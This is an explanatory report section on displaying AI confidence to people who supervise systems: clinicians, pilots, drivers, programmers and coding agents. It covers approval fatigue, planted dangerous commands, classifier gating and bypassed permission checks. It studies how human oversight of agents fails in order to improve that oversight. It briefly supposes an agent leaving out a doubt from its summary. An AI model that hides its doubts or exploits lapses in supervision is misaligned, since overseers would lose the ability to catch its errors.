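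Clinicians who show automation bias in an experiment won't necessarily accept everything an AI advises in a clinic. A survey participant may have only an image and the AI's advice, while a clinician at work knows the patient, has already formed a view and is responsible for what happens. Displayed confidence might then be most useful for showing which disagreements with the AI deserve a second look. Testing this would require a live trial that gave all clinicians the same advice and varied only whether they saw the AI's confidence.

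Working conditions also affect how clinicians use AI. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors in Germany who used AI and were training in general practice. Some said it was tempting to accept an answer without checking because they often worked alone and couldn't quickly ask a colleague. Three described cases in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by the AI. Most compared its answers with guidelines or other sources, but they also relied on their own knowledge to notice errors. A low confidence score could help when a doctor lacks that knowledge, as long as the doctor can consult a source or a colleague.

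These interviews rely on doctors' accounts of their own behaviour, and people may not notice when an AI has influenced them. The interviews are therefore better evidence about working conditions than about how common automation bias is.

Trials should also follow clinicians for longer. Only one study in the review looked at how clinicians used AI over time, and none gave them feedback on their performance. A display that makes clinicians more careful in a 20-minute survey could lose its effect after a month of false alarms, or become more useful as clinicians learn what the numbers mean.

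Showing that a display improves patients' health is harder still, because most changes in decisions don't affect the outcome. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 renewals go out with a wrong dose, and that one in ten of these harms the patient. With a confidence display, clinicians correct ten of the wrong doses but wrongly change four right ones, so 44 wrong doses go out. Harm falls from 5 to 4.4 patients per 1,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

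To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 200,000 renewals in each group, or about 20,000 if it counted wrong doses instead of harmed patients. Both figures assume that renewals are independent. A trial that assigned whole clinics or clinicians to a display would need more, because renewals handled by the same people tend to have similar results.

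## Showing uncertainty to people supervising a system as it runs

In most of the experiments so far, people looked at the AI's result after it had finished its work, but a supervisor oversees work in progress, usually while doing something else. If a clinician sees a patient while three agents prepare renewals, an agent's confidence can drop and recover before she next looks at the screen.

In a hypothetical example, a supervisor checks each agent once every six minutes. One agent finds two patients with the same name, and its confidence in the run falls to 52%. Two minutes later, it has opened one of their charts and its confidence is back at 95% because everything in that chart fits together. The supervisor has a one-in-three chance of checking while the figure is low. Otherwise she sees 95%, although the agent may have the wrong chart. The timing of her check matters much less if the display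 keeps the lowest figure and shows which step it came from.

The direction of change in confidence matters too. A confidence of 70% is a reason to look at the run if it has fallen from 95%, but if it has risen from 40% after the patient answered a question, it may be better to leave the agent alone.

Stepping in also takes longer in the middle of a run. A dermatologist who judges an AI's diagnosis has the image in front of her, but a clinician who takes over a prescription renewal at step 4 has to find out which chart the agent opened, what the patient wrote and which checks the agent ran. If that takes three minutes, a warning one minute before the prescription goes out is too late unless the agent waits.

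### Four places to show uncertainty

The table compares four places where a designer could show the renewal agent's uncertainty.

| Place | What the clinician sees | What she can still change | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | Confidence beside each action | Anything the agent hasn't yet done, if she is watching | A doubtful step among many routine ones |
| Approval requests | The action that is waiting, and the confidence in it | That action, before it takes effect | Doubts from earlier steps, and anything the agent does without asking |
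| Status display | Current confidence in the run | The rest of the run | A brief dip, and the step that caused it |
| Final summary | The result, with any doubts on record | Only what she can undo | The chance to prevent the error |

Showing a supervisor the agent's confidence at every step gives her the earliest chance to correct an error. But a dozen five-step runs produce 60 figures, a dozen 50-step runs produce 600, and most of those figures will be high, so she will probably stop reading them. Step confidence may work better as a log that she searches when something else makes her suspicious.

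When the agent requests approval, it waits for an answer, so the supervisor doesn't have to be watching at the right moment. (An earlier section covers the rules for when to ask.) In the renewal, the agent would naturally ask just before step 5. The request should show the confidence in the whole run and any unresolved doubts, because confidence in step 5 alone can be high even when an earlier doubt about the patient's identity remains.

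A status display lets a supervisor compare several agents at a glance, but only while she is watching it. A sound or flash when confidence drops can alert her when she isn't watching, but it also brings back the false alarms described earlier.

A final summary interrupts her least but may come after the prescription has gone out. Holding step 5 until she has read the summary would turn the summary into an approval request. The agent might also leave out a doubt it wrongly treats as settled, so it would be safer to have ordinary software list every step that fell below a set level of confidence.

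### Pilots and changing confidence

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a display of changing confidence with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped the pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change during the flight.

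Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more closely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working. Reversing matters because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for nearly opposite responses. A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 80% of the time, for example, has no reason to think a given warning is wrong.

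The aircraft also gave these pilots feedback during the flight, so they could combine the aid's confidence with evidence that their response was failing. A clinician who approves a wrong dose sees no sign of the error that afternoon. The updates might still help her before she approves the dose, but afterwards she would have less evidence to change her mind.

### Drivers and the effort of watching

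*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a much simpler signal. People in a driving simulator worked on other tasks while the car drove itself. Some saw a symbol of an uncertain-looking face when the situation was unclear. If the automation then failed, these drivers had more time left before a collision than drivers who hadn't seen the symbol. They also seemed more aware of the situation and of the system's limits, and they trusted the system more.

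*Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes another experiment from 2013, in which Helldin and colleagues showed drivers a car's uncertainty on a scale of seven bars. Drivers who saw the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other things, but took over faster when they had to. A busy supervisor would want a display to have both effects.

Kunze and colleagues' own experiment, with 34 drivers, found a drawback. The car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes while the drivers searched for targets on a tablet. Half of them also had a display with an animated heartbeat and a number that rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as fog cut visibility from about a kilometre to 90 metres. At the end, in the thickest fog, the car alerted the driver to take over seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle, while another car was passing on the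 right.

| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 1.6 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Time to first response | 2.4 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| Right answers about the traffic around them | 49% | 68% |
| Effort (on a seven-point scale) | 3.7 | 5.5 |

The shortest time to collision measures how close a driver came to a crash, so longer is better. All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the one in time to first response. The display therefore probably helped more by preparing drivers before the takeover request than by speeding up their reactions. When the fog thickened 40 seconds before the takeover, drivers with the display increased the share of time they spent looking at the road by 22 percentage points. Drivers without it could see the same fog through the windscreen,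 but they did not significantly change where they looked, and their trust in the car did not vary with visibility.

Watching the display took effort, and the drivers disliked having to do it. They completed fewer tasks on the tablet than the other group, even when the display showed the least uncertainty. Before the takeover, they spent 12% of their time looking at the display. At that rate, a clinician would spend almost an hour of an eight-hour day looking at a status display. However, the drivers did not rate mental demand or frustration significantly higher than the other group did.

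The heartbeat animation may not be the only reason the takeovers were safer. The screen also flashed red for half a second whenever the heartbeat sped up, which may have made drivers look up. If so, a designer could keep the flash and drop the animation, saving drivers much of the effort. Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that people can notice without looking straight at them.

### From cockpits to software agents

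Some of these findings should also apply to software agents because they are about human attention. People adjust better to confidence that changes with the situation than to a single reliability figure, and a display they have to watch takes time from their other work even when nothing is wrong.

Signals as reliable as those in the driving studies are harder to get from agents. In the experiment by Kunze and colleagues, the only takeover came when the display showed its highest uncertainty. Agents' warnings are much less reliable, and in the household game described earlier, agents were usually still confident when they made their first mistake. Helldin and colleagues' drivers could safely look away for longer because the bars were informative. A clinician who did the same with a display that showed high confidence during most errors would be worse off than if she had checked at random.

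A driver who looks up can see a stopped vehicle for herself, but a clinician supervising an agent sees only its record of what it did. To check whether the agent opened the wrong chart, she has to compare the date of birth in the original message with the one in the chart, so a warning should link directly to both.

Unlike a car at 70 miles an hour, most software agents can stop and wait. The clinician doesn't need to take over within seven seconds if the agent stops before issuing the prescription. But the patient has to wait longer, and if several agents stop at once, the clinician gets a queue of half-finished cases that she has to understand one by one.

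People who supervise agents may also have had less practice than the drivers in Kunze and colleagues' study, who all had a driving licence and spent 30 to 40 minutes on practice drives that included emergency manoeuvres. Someone who supervises an agent may never have practised taking over from it, and may not know how to do the task without it.

### Highlighting doubtful code

Programmers who use AI to write code have to find errors in text that may look fine. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers three short tasks in the Python language. Each task came with a flawed solution by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Every programmer worked with

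- one solution without highlights,
- one with highlights on the tokens to which Codex had given a low probability,
- one with highlights on the tokens that people were likely to change.

For the last version, the researchers had six other programmers repair each solution and highlighted the tokens that at least four of them changed. Both kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of text (205 and 203 characters across the tasks).

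| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (limit 10 minutes) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no clear benefit over showing the code alone. Many of the highlights fell on correct code, such as the start of a loop or the name of a new variable, where Codex could have continued in several valid ways. They also missed plain errors, including a wrong function name. Here, the weakness of token probabilities discussed earlier wasted people's time and attention.

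Programmers were significantly faster when the highlights marked code likely to be changed than when they marked low-probability tokens. The evidence that they were faster than with no highlights is weaker, partly because many people must have reached the ten-minute limit. The difference in tests passed looks large but could be due to chance.

Even so, 8.6 minutes is close to the best that highlights could do on these tasks, because the highlights came from people who had already repaired the same code. A real product would have to predict changes to new code, perhaps from records of how programmers edited earlier suggestions. In one task, the only highlight marked an extra zero. Deleting the zero made the program pass every test, but it still failed in a case that the tests didn't cover, which a programmer who trusted the highlights would have missed.

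In interviews, the programmers preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they thought could distract them. They also wanted to know why code was uncertain and to set the highlighting threshold themselves. An agent's supervisor might want the same things. But these programmers had the code open and had to make it work, so the highlights guided reading they would have done anyway.

### Approval fatigue

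People who supervise coding agents don't always read what they approve. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading. The figure alone can't show this, because most of the commands are probably harmless and deserve approval. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found a mistake. Still, a plan has a practical advantage for a supervisor because it shows several steps together, before the agent carries out any of them, in terms she can compare with what she wanted.

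In a more direct test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Regular users could easily pass 50 requests. Anthropic says they spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so one request every five minutes would come to 240 a week.

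The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, because they had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been people who approve quickly. Anthropic was also using the results to support a change to its product. But these problems are unlikely to fully explain a rejection rate as low as 13.6% for a clearly dangerous command.

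The change took effect in August 2026 for new sessions on most individual and team plans. An automated classifier now checks each action and blocks the risky ones, and approval requests resume after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In the comparison with the testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught six. If users are no more attentive than the testers, asking them to approve whatever the classifier lets through would catch very few additional dangerous commands.

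People might read requests more carefully if they saw only a few doubtful ones each day, but the study didn't test that. The commands it used were clearly dangerous, and a plausible but wrong dose would probably be much harder for a classifier to recognise. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### From approving to interrupting

Many users turn permission requests off. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

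An earlier analysis, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn is a stretch of work between the moment Claude starts and the moment it stops.)

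Anthropic thinks experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and people who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors they caught. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction 32% of the time, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time.

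The length of an agent's turn affects where uncertainty is worth showing. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a note at the end will often come soon enough. But by early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes. Few people would watch a status display for that long, so turns this long need an alert or a planned stop.

Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. It stops most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops are to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A study would need to compare errors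 in runs with and without these questions to show that they help.

People supervised agents less on harder work in another of Anthropic's datasets, which covers agents that other companies build on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions, and in checks it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower.

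Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, since this would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. The company benefits from selling agents that run with fewer interruptions, but its tester study supports the point about approvals. This doesn't show that watching and interrupting works better, because nobody planted dangerous actions in the experienced users' sessions to see how many they would stop.

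Capability gating, described earlier, could limit approval requests to irreversible actions. Anthropic classed 0.8% of the actions in the same dataset as irreversible, so 1,000 actions would lead to about eight requests. The renewal agent would benefit much less because one in five of its actions sends a prescription to a pharmacy. That would lead to 200 requests per 1,000 actions, more than enough to cause approval fatigue. The clinic would have to choose among these requests based on the confidence in each run or the danger of the drug.

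Software is easier to supervise than medicine because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. As Anthropic points out, checking an agent's output in some fields takes the same expertise as producing it, so people in those fields may move away from step-by-step approval more slowly or differently.

### Testing a display on agent supervisors

None of these studies tested whether showing supervisors a software agent's uncertainty at each step helped them catch more errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the highlights and measured the quality of the result, but their programmers worked on finished code rather than supervising a run in progress. The pilot and driver experiments varied a live display, but for physical systems with strong signals. Anthropic's testers supervised actions one at a time and faced a known danger, but nobody varied a confidence display.

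A small change to the tester study would fill much of the gap. Half the testers could see the agent's confidence in each action, while the other half saw the same requests without it. The confidence figures would have to come from a real estimator, so that some dangerous commands had high confidence and some harmless ones had low confidence. Researchers would count the harmless commands people rejected as well as the dangerous ones they caught, because a display that simply made people more suspicious of every command would raise both. With 1,053 testers split into two groups, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in caught commands from 13.6% to 20%.
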